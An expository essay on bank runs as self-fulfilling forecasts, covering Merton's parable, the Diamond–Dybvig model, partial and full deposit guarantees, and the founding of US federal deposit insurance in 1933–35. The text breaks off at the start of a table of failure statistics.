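# Deposit insurance and self-fulfilling forecasts: changing the institution or controlling the prediction

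## How the expectation of a bank failure can cause one

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money at about the same time because they fear the bank will not be able to pay them later. The withdrawals can themselves leave the bank unable to pay. A forecast that a bank will fail may therefore be self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes true only because people believe it and act on it. To prevent runs, American governments have punished people for spreading gloomy talk about banks. Since 1934, the federal government has also backed deposit insurance, a promise to repay deposits up to a limit if a bank fails.

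### What a bank does with deposits

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money to people who will repay it over years. *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), the Nobel Prize's popular account of that year's economics prize, describes how this arrangement resolves a conflict between borrowers and savers. Someone borrowing to buy a house has to know that the lender will not suddenly demand the money back, while a saver wants at least some savings available for an unexpected bill. Savers do not all get unexpected bills on the same day, so a bank can satisfy both groups by keeping enough cash for ordinary withdrawals and lending out much of the rest.

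The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, reports that at the end of 2025 the country's 4,336 insured banks and savings institutions held $18.4 trillion in domestic deposits and had $13.5 trillion out in loans. Most of the money behind deposits is therefore tied up in things like home mortgages and business loans. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* opens with Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which the manager George Bailey tells his customers, "Your money's in Joe's house." Because its money is lent out, even a well-run ordinary bank could not repay all its depositors in one afternoon.

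A bank is illiquid when it is short of cash now, though its assets may be worth more than its debts, and it may need only time to recover. It is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth, whatever its depositors do, and it then needs new money. Illiquidity can turn into insolvency through a fire sale, in which a bank that needs cash quickly sells its loans for whatever buyers will pay immediately. Buyers know less about the borrowers than the bank does, so they may offer less than the loans are worth.

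*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) sets out a simple model of this process, illustrated here with round numbers. Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash, has lent out $90 million, and owes its depositors $90 million. If its borrowers will repay in full, the bank is solvent with $10 million to spare. But suppose every depositor asks for cash today. The bank pays out its $10 million, first come, first served, and closes. A receiver (an official who collects what people owe a failed bank and shares it among the bank's creditors) takes over the loans. If the transfer reduces their value by a fifth, the receiver collects $72 million toward the $80 million still owed. Depositors at the front of the line get all their money and the rest get 90 cents on the dollar, even though the bank could have paid everyone in full had they waited for the borrowers to repay.

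Each depositor can see that there is no reason to hurry if the others leave their money in the bank, but that it is better to withdraw before them if they are running. Economists call a pattern of behaviour an equilibrium when nobody would gain by being the only one to change course, so both patterns are equilibria. The one in which everyone runs and the bank fails is the bad equilibrium, because a better one exists for the same bank. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig built the standard model of this in 1983, and it does not require any depositor to be foolish. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in a speech about the panic of 2008 that a panic may be "collectively irrational" and yet "entirely rational at the individual level" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review, 2015).

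### The Last National Bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and gave its best-known example. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), an essay in the *Antioch Review*, describes a fictional Last National Bank in 1932. The bank is flourishing, and a large part of its resources is liquid. One Wednesday, depositors hear that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. The lines lengthen through Thursday, and the withdrawals make the bank insolvent.

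Merton took the moral of his bank story from the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Once depositors hear a prediction about a bank, it can affect what happens to the bank, whereas predictions about Halley's comet don't affect its orbit. Merton therefore defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes behaviour making it true. He adds that the prophet will then cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along, and he calls the result a "reign of error".

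Merton uses the bank failure only as a parable. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, notes that he applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination, and this shapes what he says about remedies. His leading example is the white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and shut out of the unions took jobs from employers facing strikes, and the unionists saw their opinion confirmed. In industries where the unions later admitted Black workers, this strikebreaking virtually disappeared.

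Merton had little faith in simply telling people the truth. False ideas, he writes, do not quietly vanish when they meet it. An educational campaign against prejudice would have to rely on teachers, many of whom shared the prejudice, and those who did not would be risking their posts. He returns to the bank near the end of the essay because banking offered him a case where something else seemed to have worked. In the 1920s, he reports, an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations. In the four years around the crash of 1929 the average was 2,276. In the twelve years after the creation of the FDIC it was 28. (He dates the middle period loosely. Four years at 2,276 makes about 9,100, close to the roughly 9,000 failures that Correia and colleagues give for the Great Depression, so his four years probably reach further into the 1930s than his wording suggests.)

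Merton concludes that millions of depositors had stopped running on banks because "deliberate institutional change has removed the grounds for panic". Three averages cannot establish that cause. He mentions "other banking legislation" alongside the insurance, and thousands of the weakest banks had already closed by 1934. He also allows that legislation may not have ended panics for good. In his account, the change gave depositors much less reason to withdraw their money, even if they still believed their bank was unsound. He writes that the self-fulfilling prophecy "operates only in the absence of deliberate institutional controls".

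For banks, there is a further reason why the truth may not be enough, which Merton does not give. His depositors are mistaken about the bank, but those in the numerical example above could all have read accurate accounts, known that the bank was solvent, and run anyway because each was worried about the others. According to Money and Banking, depositors need only fear that the bank has too little capital to absorb the losses from a fire sale. Even a rumour of a run could start one. Diamond once said that "even sunspots could cause runs if everyone believed that they did". In practice, though, runs tend to follow some event that casts real doubt on the value of a bank's assets. This fits the parable poorly, because a forecast of failure based on real bad news may well be right.

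### Three ways for a gloomy forecast to come true

Merton could stipulate that his bank was sound. But a correct prediction that a real bank will fail may be correct for quite different reasons, and the example of the $90 million bank helps to separate them.

The forecast may be true whatever people do, like an astronomer's prediction about a comet. If the borrowers are going to repay only $70 million, the bank will have $80 million in all to cover debts of $90 million, and it will fail even if no depositor hears anything bad about it. Correia and colleagues call depositors who never withdraw "sleepy", and a bank with enough of them can be insolvent while still having enough cash for everyone who does withdraw. It then fails when the loans fall due and the borrowers don't repay enough.

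The forecast may also be true only because people believe it. This is the case with Millingville's bank, and with the example bank when its borrowers will repay the full $90 million. On the assumptions above, such a failure is possible whenever borrowers will repay at least $80 million but less than $100 million. Below $80 million, the bank is already insolvent. At $100 million or more, the receiver could lose a fifth of the loans' value and still pay everyone in full, so nobody would gain by withdrawing first. The width of this range depends on arrangements that people can change. If the bank could borrow from other banks against the full value of its loans, it could meet any run, and the range would disappear.

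A forecast can also hasten a failure that was already coming. Suppose the depositors of the insolvent bank described earlier, whose borrowers will repay $70 million, realize that it will fail. They run, and the bank closes this week instead of in two years. Liberty Street Economics' *Bank Failures* (2026), a summary of the research on the New York Fed's blog, describes such a run as determining when and how the bank fails without being the root cause. Anyone watching would still take the run for the cause. The forecast does cost some depositors money. If everyone had waited, each would have recovered about 89 cents on the dollar. After the run, the first in line have their whole dollar and the rest get 70 cents. However, an insolvent bank that stays open may go on losing money, in which case closing it early reduces the losses.

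After a bank fails, it is hard to tell whether the fear of failure caused the collapse or correctly anticipated it, because either way the bank has closed and the forecaster was right. The Bank of the United States (a private bank, despite the name) failed in December 1930, the largest American bank failure up to that time. According to the Richmond Fed's *Bank Failures*, the economist Milton Friedman still maintained half a century later that a run had brought down a "perfectly good bank", which would make the fear self-fulfilling. Other scholars have pointed to its rapid expansion in the 1920s, its heavy lending on real estate in a falling market, and its use of fraud to hide its weaknesses. On their account, depositors were late in noticing problems that bank examiners already knew about.

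A forecast can also turn out to be wrong even though people believe it. Correia and colleagues cite a study of an Indian bank that survived a run started by a rumour, partly because of deposit insurance and partly because long-standing customers trusted the bank. Merton mentions in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that keeps it from coming true. An example would be a warning that led a bank's owners to put in more capital in time to prevent its failure.

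### Two places to intervene

A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money. Their decision depends on what they have heard and what they stand to lose. A government can try to change what forecasters say by punishing rumours, pressuring newspapers or issuing reassurances, or it can change what depositors would lose if the forecast were right.

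Deposit insurance changes the institution and leaves people free to predict a failure. If every depositor in the example is promised a full dollar whatever happens, no one gains by withdrawing first. No run begins, so in theory the insurance never has to pay out, as the Nobel Prize account observes. Money and Banking calls a deposit with a government guarantee "information-insensitive" because news about the bank's assets no longer affects how attractive the deposit is to hold. This all depends on depositors trusting the government to pay. Emergency loans from a central bank and more capital from the bank's owners also change the institution, since they make depositors who wait less likely to lose money.

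Suppressing only the harmful forecasts requires identifying those that are true solely because people believe them. Fifty years later, scholars still could not agree on whether the Bank of the United States had faced that kind. A censor who guesses wrong suppresses a warning that would have been true whatever people believed. An insurer does not have to sort forecasts, which is a large practical advantage, but insurance also makes depositors less likely to act on correct ones. An insolvent bank can then keep its deposits and stay open, and a solvent one can take bigger risks without fear of a run.

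An AI system that millions of people consult could give them all the same forecast within hours. When believing a forecast can make it come true, should the system's developers control what it predicts, or should governments and firms change what people stand to lose, so that the system can make the prediction openly without doing harm?

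## Why a run is one of two possible outcomes, and how a guarantee leaves only one

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model of bank runs, mostly in algebra. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) reworks it as an example with 100 depositors that is small enough to follow by hand.

### A bank whose investments are perfectly safe

Each of the 100 people starts with $1. They can put it into an investment that pays $2 at maturity, or just their $1 back if they cash it in early. The investment carries no other risk. Later, 25 of them will need their money early, perhaps for a medical bill, and the other 75 will be able to wait. Nobody knows in advance which group they will be in.

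People who invest alone end up with $1 or $2, and they get the $1 just when they most need money. A bank can narrow that gap by taking everyone's dollar and promising $1.28 to depositors who withdraw early and about $1.81 to those who wait. The average payment is slightly lower ($1.68 instead of $1.75), but people who dislike risk will accept that. The deal works like insurance against needing cash early. An ordinary insurance company could not sell it, because nobody can check whether a customer really needs the money. The bank can't check either, so it has to pay $1.28 to whoever asks, in order of arrival, until it runs out of money.

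If only the 25 people with urgent needs withdraw, the bank cashes in $32 of its investments to pay them $1.28 each. The other $68 doubles to $136, which gives the 75 patient depositors $1.81 each. A patient depositor who expects this will wait, since $1.81 is more than $1.28.

But each early withdrawal uses up $1.28 that would have grown to $2.56, which leaves less for those who wait. If a share *f* of depositors withdraws early, each of the others receives 2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*) dollars. With 50 early withdrawals, that comes to $1.44, so waiting is still worthwhile. With 60, it comes to $1.16, and a patient depositor would do better to take the $1.28 now. The two choices pay the same when 56.25% of depositors withdraw early. By the 79th withdrawal, nothing is left for anyone who waits, because 79 payments of $1.28 exceed $100.

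In a full run, the first 78 people in line get $1.28 each, the next gets the remaining 16 cents, and the last 21 get nothing. Together, the depositors receive $100. They would have received $168 if the patient ones had waited, and $175 if they had never used a bank. The bank's investments were sound, but it lost the returns because it had to cash them in before they matured, as when a lender pulls out of a half-built shopping centre. Diamond and Dybvig argue that much of the economic damage from real bank runs happens this way, when banks call in loans and production stops.

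The bank could make itself safe from runs by promising only $1 for early withdrawals, but depositors could then do just as well by investing alone. In this model, promising more than $1 makes the bank worth using but also exposes it to runs.

### Forecasting the number of withdrawals

Suppose someone all the depositors trust announces what share of them will withdraw early. Each patient depositor works out what waiting would pay if the announcement were right, then decides whether to wait. The table is calculated from Diamond's numbers, and its last column assumes that the government guarantees both of the bank's promised payments in full.

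| Share announced | Payment for waiting, if the announcement is right and there is no insurance | Share that actually withdraws, no insurance | Share that actually withdraws, full insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.81 | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | $1.63 | 25% | 25% |
| 55% | $1.32 | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | $1.16 | 100% | 25% |
| 80% | nothing | 100% | 25% |
| 100% | nothing | 100% | 25% |

A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people react to it. Without insurance, forecasts of 25% withdrawals (the good equilibrium) and 100% withdrawals (the bank run) are both fixed points. Both are stable, because a forecast close to either one leads to the same withdrawals as the fixed point itself. An announcement of 27% produces 25% withdrawals, and one of 97% produces 100%.

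There is also a fixed point at 56.25%. Patient depositors who hear that forecast don't care whether they withdraw or wait, so it could come true if about 42% of them withdrew. If slightly more withdrew, the rest would want to join them, and if slightly fewer did, they would all want to wait. In his Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*, Dybvig (2022) compares equilibria to places where a ball can rest on a surface. He sets aside this one, which is like a ball balanced on top of a hill.

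A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer a forecast of 25% over one of 100%, because either will turn out exactly right. A perfect record would not show that the forecaster was harmless.

But depositors' expectations have to change a lot to move them from one stable outcome to the other. A patient depositor who expects 25 withdrawals has to start expecting more than 56. Diamond concludes that a run needs a trigger that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could be enough, even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, because they might still expect others to act on it. He adds that a bank would be wise to have a large lobby, since passersby who see a line stretching into the street may conclude that a run has begun. Diamond and Dybvig include "a negative government forecast" in their list of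 possible triggers, though such a forecast would do very little if only one depositor heard it.

Full insurance changes the table because a patient depositor now gets $1.81 for waiting, whatever everyone else does. This is always more than the $1.28 from withdrawing early, so 25% of depositors withdraw whether the forecaster announces 25% or 100%. The forecaster can still predict a run, but the prediction will be wrong. Only one fixed point is left, and there the bank can pay everyone from its own investments, so the government never has to spend anything.

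### What the bank could do by itself

A bank that knows exactly how many people will need cash can get the same result without a government. It announces that it will pay the first 25 people and then suspend convertibility, refusing further withdrawals until the investments mature. Patient depositors then know that their $1.81 is safe and have no reason to withdraw early, so the bank never has to refuse anyone. Any limit from 25 to 56 would work, because waiting would still pay more than $1.28. George Selgin, in a critique of the model for the Cato Institute, emphasizes that the supposedly fragile bank in its simplest version can therefore prevent runs through its own contract with depositors.

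This solution falls short when the number of people who need cash is unpredictable. Suppose it could be anything from 10 to 70. If the bank stops paying after 50 withdrawals, it turns away 20 people with urgent needs if 70 people need cash. If it will pay all 70, a run is possible again, because patient depositors do better to withdraw once they expect more than 56 others to do so.

Even a little uncertainty about how many people will need cash early prevents the bank from offering the ideal deal. By Diamond's formula, the best early payment would be about $1.31 if 20 people needed cash and $1.26 if 30 did, but a bank that pays people as they arrive doesn't know the final number until it has paid most of them. Diamond and Dybvig prove that for this reason no contract between the bank and its depositors can share the risk perfectly when early needs are random, although suspending withdrawals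 is usually better than having no defence against runs.

A threat to suspend withdrawals also has to be believable and well timed. Telling depositors that the bank will lock its doors if there is a run is itself a gloomy forecast. Dybvig doubts that it would calm anyone, since depositors may try to get their money out while they still can.

Selgin replies that suspension does less harm in reality than in the model, where depositors cannot buy anything until the bank pays them. Real people can often spend their deposits without withdrawing cash, for example by writing cheques, if merchants keep accepting cheques on the suspended bank. He notes that private clearinghouses (associations of banks that settled payments between their members) kept processing cheques during earlier American suspensions, whereas the banks closed altogether in the national bank holiday of 1933. This is a good reason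 to think that the harm depends on how a suspension is done. It also depends on whether merchants are willing to hold deposits at a bank that has stopped paying.

### Where the insurer's money would come from

If all 100 depositors withdrew, the bank would owe them $128 and have only $100. Depositors have to believe the government's promise to cover the $28 shortfall, even if the government never expects to pay it.

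In Diamond and Dybvig's scheme, the government raises the money by taxing the people who withdrew. It can set the tax after seeing total withdrawals, whereas a bank can't take back money it has already paid out. If more people withdraw than could really need cash, the government takes 28 cents of every $1.28 and returns it to the bank, which then has to cash in only $1 of investments for each withdrawal. The rest of the investments can mature, so each depositor who waits gets $2, while one who joins the run keeps only $1 after tax. Patient depositors therefore have no reason to join, and the government never has to collect the tax.

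That result applies when the bank knows how many people will need cash. When the number is random, the government does collect some tax in ordinary times, to adjust the early payment to how many people turned out to need it. The two authors acknowledge that a badly designed tax could then leave people worse off than no insurance would.

A private insurer would find it much harder to make the same promise. It cannot tax anyone, so it would need enough reserves to cover a run on the whole banking system, and those reserves couldn't be used for long-term investment. Diamond regards the government's main advantage as its ability to raise money it hasn't set aside.

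Neil Wallace, an economist whose criticism Selgin takes up, objected that the model makes the bank serve people in order of arrival but lets the government wait for the full count of withdrawals. J. Huston McCulloch and Min-Teh Yu added that if the bank could wait too, it could write the "tax" into its own contracts and would not need the government. Their logic is right, but in practice a government can tax people months after they leave a bank, and it is hard to see how a bank could routinely do the same. Actual deposit insurance does not rely on taxing people who run, so the model's tax is more useful as an illustration of how a promise can be credible without cash set aside to back it.

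Emergency loans from a central bank could also remove the bad equilibrium, and they have the same effect as insurance when the bank's assets are safe. Dybvig thinks they are less reliable in practice because the central bank might refuse to lend, for example if it decides that the shortage of cash is due to fraud. Depositors who fear a refusal may still run. An insurance law commits the government to pay depositors whether or not anyone thinks the bank deserves help. But people may still doubt that the insurer has enough money, or doubt the government behind it.

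### When the loans may be bad

Every conclusion so far assumes that investments always pay off. Selgin considers this a serious weakness in the case for insurance because it leaves out moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. He cites a model by Denise Hazlett in which the bank can choose between safe and risky investments. In that model, when early needs are known, suspension prevents runs without encouraging risk-taking, whereas insurance encourages it.

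Dybvig calls the model's safe investments "a feature, not a bug". Everybody already knew that a bank with bad loans could fail, and the model was meant to show that a bank with perfect loans could fail too. This is a fair defence of using the assumption to explain runs, but a weaker defence of using it to assess insurance, because the guarantee costs nothing only if there are no bad banks to pay for. Diamond and Dybvig themselves wrote in 1983 that risky assets would create a moral hazard problem and that insurance would probably have to come with regulation.

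The earlier example of the $90 million bank is based on a model by Correia and colleagues that allows loan quality to vary. That bank was insolvent if its borrowers would repay less than $80 million, and safe from runs if they would repay at least $100 million. For any bank with deposits *D* and cash *C*, whose loans would lose a fraction *ρ* of their value in a receivership, the two thresholds are *D* − *C* and (*D* − *C*)/(1 − *ρ*).

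In the band between the thresholds, the bank fails only if depositors run, so either a forecast of survival or a forecast of failure can come true. Diamond's bank with 100 depositors is always in this band.

Full deposit insurance prevents failure only for banks in the middle band. Banks above the band were not in danger from a run. Below it, insurance stops depositors from running, but the bank still fails when its loans fall due. If the borrowers in the example repay only $70 million, the insurer has to pay the missing $10 million. The guarantee therefore costs the insurer nothing only when the bank is solvent. An insurer that can't tell which banks are solvent has to guarantee them all, and Correia and colleagues estimate that only a modest share of past failures came from the middle band.

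The band can also move or shrink without a government guarantee. If other banks will lend up to 90% of what the loans are worth, the upper threshold in the example falls from $100 million to about $89 million. If the owners put in another $8 million in cash, the thresholds fall to $72 million and $90 million, and a bank whose borrowers will repay the full $90 million can now survive a run.

Selgin makes a similar point using work by Kevin Dowd. Diamond and Dybvig's bank has no shareholders to absorb losses. If shareholders put $28 into Diamond's example, the bank could pay $1.28 to all 100 depositors at once, and patient ones would never need to run. Selgin is right that the model doesn't show that government insurance is the only remedy. But $28 of capital for $100 of deposits is a lot. Dowd accepts that shareholders would want a return on it, so the best amount might be lower and leave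 some risk of a run.

### What decides the outcome in the middle band

A bank in the middle band can either survive or fail, and the simplest explanation for which happens is that depositors respond to a random public event. Economists call this event a "sunspot" because it need not have anything to do with the bank. The chance that it sets off a run may be the same for every bank in the band, but Correia and colleagues think it more realistic that weaker banks are more likely to suffer a run.

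This answer makes the theory hard to test. Canada's banks had almost no runs in the 1930s, while American banks had many. Selgin complains that someone who attributes runs to sunspots could explain this by saying that Canada was lucky. In *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005), Goldstein and Pauzner object that the original model gives no way to calculate how likely a run is, so economists cannot use it to determine whether people are better off with banks than without them.

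They solve this by assuming that the investments sometimes fail and that each depositor has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of how likely that is. They adapted this method, known as global games, from work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme and later by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Small differences between these estimates are enough to leave only one equilibrium.

Some estimates are so bad that a depositor would withdraw whatever the others did, and some are so good that a depositor would wait regardless. A patient depositor whose estimate is just above the "withdraw regardless" range can't see the others' estimates but knows that many are probably a little worse, so many people will certainly withdraw. This depositor does best to withdraw too. Someone with a slightly better estimate takes this into account and also withdraws, and so on up the scale. The same reasoning works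 downward from the depositors who are certain to wait. The two chains meet at a single cut-off, and patient depositors run if their estimates are below it and wait if they are above it. A depositor exactly at the cut-off thinks every share of withdrawals is equally likely, from only the people who need cash up to everyone.

Goldstein and Pauzner stress that many of these runs are still panics. For a range of estimates below the cut-off, depositors withdraw only because they expect others to. Bad news about the bank sets off the panic because depositors infer from it what others are likely to do. This reconciles the evidence that runs follow bad news with the idea that fear of other depositors drives them. The model also makes testable predictions, for example that banks promising more for early withdrawals will have more runs. *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*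 presents a more recent model with a similar cut-off, but its depositors estimate how much the bank's loans would fetch if it called them in early.

A trusted public forecast matters in both kinds of model, for somewhat different reasons. In the sunspot model, it can be the event that everyone reacts to. Its accuracy doesn't matter as long as depositors expect each other to act on it.

In a global game, the forecast is also evidence about the bank. A depositor who hears a gloomy forecast lowers their own estimate of the bank's health and knows that everyone else has done the same, so the forecast has more effect than equally good evidence received in private. It can tip a bank over the cut-off. If depositors trust the forecaster so much that they ignore their own estimates, they all have the same information again. The disagreement that left only one equilibrium is gone, so both outcomes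 are possible, and the result may depend on what depositors expect each other to do.

### Guarantees that cover only part of the money

Dybvig insists that only full deposit insurance removes the reason to run. Suppose the government guaranteed Diamond's patient depositors at least $1.20 for waiting. If they expected a run, they would still rather try for $1.28 now, so the forecast-response table would be the same as without insurance. The guarantee would reduce their losses if the bank failed, but their run could still cause the failure.

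Real insurance usually has a limit for each depositor, so it covers most people completely and leaves those with large deposits partly exposed. If the government fully insures 40 of the 75 patient depositors in Diamond's example, the other 35 may still run. Together with the 25 people who need cash, they make 60, which is past the tipping point of 56.25. The insurance moves the bad fixed point from 100% to 60% but does not remove it. If the run happens, the bank has only $1.16 for each of the 40 people who stayed, and the insurer has to add about 65 cents each.

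If the government insures 44 of the patient depositors, however, at most 56 people will withdraw. Waiting then pays about $1.29 even if every uninsured depositor runs, so none of them has a reason to run. Insurance can therefore prevent runs without covering everyone, but the protection can disappear suddenly when a few more deposits fall outside the limit. The "sleepy" depositors that Correia and colleagues describe have an effect similar to that of insurance.

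Allen, Carletti and colleagues (2018), in *Government Guarantees and Financial Stability*, add guarantees to Goldstein and Pauzner's model and let banks change what they promise depositors in response. In their numerical example, the state of the economy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and without any guarantee there is a run whenever it is below 0.463. The government then guarantees each depositor a minimum that is roughly a quarter of what the bank promises for early withdrawals. Runs now happen only below 0.373, so their probability falls from about 46% to 37%. (The example illustrates how the model works and is not an estimate for real banks.)

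Partial insurance lowers the chance of a run in this example from 46 to 37 percent, but it doesn't reduce panics, which are runs caused only by fear of what other depositors will do. Panics account for about 1.2 percentage points of the chance of a run without insurance and about 1.8 with it. Most runs happen when the bank's prospects are so poor that depositors would withdraw whatever they expected others to do. The guarantee helps mainly because depositors who wait will get something even if the bank's investments fail, so they are willing to wait when prospects are worse.

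Allen and colleagues also model a guarantee aimed only at panics. If the investments succeed, the government promises patient depositors their full payment, however many others withdraw. This eliminates panics and never costs the government anything, just as in Diamond and Dybvig's model. But banks that no longer fear panics raise the early payment from about 1.01 to 1.11 for each unit deposited, which gives depositors more reason to withdraw when the investments' prospects look bad. The overall probability of a run rises to about 49%, higher than with no guarantee. Depositors are still slightly better off, because they receive more when they need cash early. The model does not let banks choose riskier investments, so it leaves out one of the main ways they might respond to insurance.

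## What happened to bank runs after federal insurance began in 1934

In the models, a guarantee prevents runs if depositors trust it and it covers enough of them. When the United States began insuring deposits in 1934, it had thousands of weak banks, a new insurer and a low coverage limit. Runs became rare and stayed rare for decades. Insurance was only part of the reason, because the worst runs had ended nine months before it took effect and the government made many other changes to banking around the same time.

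### The panic of 1933 and how it ended

According to the FDIC's *A Brief History of Deposit Insurance in the United States* (1998), the bank failures of the 1920s caused little concern because most of the banks were small and rural, and many had a reputation for bad management. Late in 1930, a new wave of failures led people in many places to withdraw their deposits in cash. Banks raised the cash by cutting back on loans and selling assets, which lowered asset prices and weakened other banks. Suspensions (closures because of financial trouble, some temporary) numbered 1,350 in 1930, 2,293 in 1931, 1,453 in 1932 and 4,000 in 1933. Depositors lost about $1.3 billion.

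On 14 February 1933, Michigan's governor declared a bank holiday, closing the state's banks to prevent the failure of one in Detroit. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that this set off the panic it was supposed to prevent, because it confirmed people's fears that banks were unsafe. Currency in circulation rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March. This fits Dybvig's worry that depositors who expect a suspension will try to get their money out first. Reassurance did not help much either. On 17 February, the Ohio governor's office announced that the state did not need a bank holiday. Ten days later, all but one of Cleveland's banks suspended payments, according to Calomiris and White (1994) in *The Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance*. By 4 March, when Franklin Roosevelt became president, banks in every state had closed or were limiting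 withdrawals.

Roosevelt closed all the country's banks from 6 March. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March, after 40 minutes of debate in the House. The act let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, lend newly printed currency to banks against a much wider range of assets. It also let the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency, buy shares in banks that needed capital. The twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks worried about losing money on the loans, so Roosevelt promised on 11 March to ask Congress to cover any losses.

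Silber argues that these measures amounted to a full guarantee of deposits in the banks that reopened. No law provided this guarantee, but the *New York Times* reported that some bankers believed the government had given one, "not officially but morally". On 12 March, Roosevelt told radio listeners that their money would be safer in a reopened bank than "under the mattress". The first banks reopened the next day, and people lined up to redeposit cash. By the end of March, they had returned two-thirds of what they had withdrawn since early February.

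Roosevelt's reassurance was a forecast that was more likely to come true if people believed it. He also said that only sound banks would reopen, although officials could not have properly examined thousands of banks in a week. The social historian Frederick Lewis Allen wrote in 1939 that the panic might have resumed if people had realized this. The speech and the guarantee came together, so it is hard to separate their effects. Silber shows that bankers and financial journalists understood the guarantee, but he acknowledges that most Americans did not read the newspaper stories about it. Even so, the promise of cash meant that banks could have paid depositors if they had kept withdrawing, which the speech alone could not ensure.

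### Why Roosevelt opposed permanent insurance

Roosevelt did not want deposit insurance. George Selgin, in a history of the law for the Cato Institute, quotes a private letter of October 1932 in which Roosevelt called it "dangerous". He expected it to make bankers lax and depositors careless, and eventually to cause "an impossible drain on the Treasury". At a press conference on 8 March 1933, he said off the record, "The government isn't going to guarantee any banks," but within days his administration had effectively done so.

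Selgin thinks Roosevelt saw no inconsistency in this. There is a reasonable case for treating the two guarantees differently, because bankers have little time to exploit a guarantee they expect to be temporary but can build a business around a permanent one. Roosevelt's Treasury secretary and the American Bankers Association shared his opposition, and opponents could point to eight state insurance schemes that had all collapsed by 1930. Although Herbert Hoover, Roosevelt's predecessor, had shared their doubts, he asked the Federal Reserve Board to consider a federal guarantee as the panic spread, but the Board preferred a bank holiday.

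The main alternative to deposit insurance was to let banks open more branches. Many states banned or restricted branches, and in 1931 only 723 of about 21,300 commercial banks had them. If a bank had a single office in a farming town, most of its borrowers could depend on the same crop and get into trouble in the same year. A bank with offices in many places could use profits from one region to absorb losses in another. Branches would have made banks less likely to become insolvent, while insurance would give depositors less reason to run when they feared insolvency.

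Small banks wanted insurance partly because it would help them survive competition from bigger ones. Henry Steagall, the Alabama congressman who led the campaign for it, said openly that his bill would preserve independent banks. Carter Glass, the leading senator on banking, favoured branch banking and opposed insurance. Members of Congress had proposed federal insurance or guarantees 150 times since 1886 without success. Calomiris and White argue that the crisis turned a dispute between groups of bankers into a matter of public concern. So many people had lost savings, or knew someone who had, that Congress could no longer reject insurance.

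Roosevelt threatened to veto any bill that included insurance, but Congress passed one anyway, and he signed the Banking Act on 16 June 1933. It created the FDIC and slightly loosened the rules on branches. The insurance covered only future failures, and Congress would not repay people whose banks had already failed. When some members tried to force repayment through in 1934, the Treasury estimated that repaying just the deposits of $2,500 or less would cost over $1 billion.

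### How the insurance worked at the start

From 1 January 1934, the FDIC insured each depositor at a bank for up to $2,500. Congress doubled the limit to $5,000 from 1 July, which covered more than 98 percent of depositors in full.

The original plan for permanent insurance, which never took effect, was more generous. It would have covered the first $10,000 in full, 75 percent of the next $40,000 and half of anything above $50,000. Someone with $100,000 in a bank would still have had good reason to join a run, because $35,000 of it would have been uninsured. In 1935, Congress instead adopted a permanent plan that kept the $5,000 limit.

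Banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System had to join the insurance program if the Treasury had licensed them to reopen. Other banks could join if state officials certified them as solvent and the FDIC approved them after its own examination. The FDIC had about three months to examine almost 8,000 of these banks. It approved 83 percent of the applicants and rejected 12 percent, and most of the rest were still awaiting a decision at the end of 1933. When the insurance began, it covered 13,201 banks, including about 90 percent of the country's commercial banks.

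Some banks passed the examination even though they were weak. The FDIC wanted banks to have capital worth at least 10 percent of their deposits after writing off bad assets, but 35 percent of the state banks it admitted from outside the Federal Reserve System had less. By the end of 1934, that share had fallen to 13 percent, mainly because the Reconstruction Finance Corporation had put money into the banks.

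Many mutual savings banks, which their depositors owned, stayed out of federal insurance or soon left it. They had suffered less from runs because they could legally restrict withdrawals, and they objected to paying the same insurance rate as riskier commercial banks. Their experience suggests that restricting withdrawals can also prevent runs, although it makes deposits less useful to people who need cash quickly.

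The Treasury contributed $150 million to set up the FDIC, and the Federal Reserve Banks contributed half of their accumulated surplus. Insured banks owed half a percent of their insurable deposits, but the FDIC collected only half of this. If the temporary fund ran out, the Treasury had to make up the difference, so the public had reason to trust the insurance regardless of the fund's size.

To set a permanent premium, the FDIC calculated that covering depositors' losses since 1865 would have cost about a third of 1 percent of all deposits each year, or a twelfth of 1 percent if the worst crisis years were left out. In 1935 Congress chose the lower rate, which made sense only if insurance and the other reforms could prevent severe crises from returning.

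Before 1934, depositors in a failed bank usually had to wait for a receiver to collect on its loans, which could take years. Customers of the Fondulac State Bank in East Peoria, Illinois, the first insured bank to fail, waited about six weeks. The state closed it in May 1934, and the FDIC set up a temporary bank to pay the depositors. Lydia Lobsiger received the first payment, a cheque for $1,250 dated 3 July. From 1935, the FDIC could also pay depositors directly or help another bank take over a failing one. Every insured bank had to display a sign saying it was insured, so that customers would notice if a bank had no sign.

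### Failures and losses after 1934

Friedman and Schwartz (1980), in *New Deal Changes in the Banking Structure and Monetary Standard*, give yearly figures for commercial bank suspensions and depositors' losses. These are the averages for insured and uninsured banks together:

| Period | Suspensions per year | Depositors' losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–29 | 635 | $63 million |
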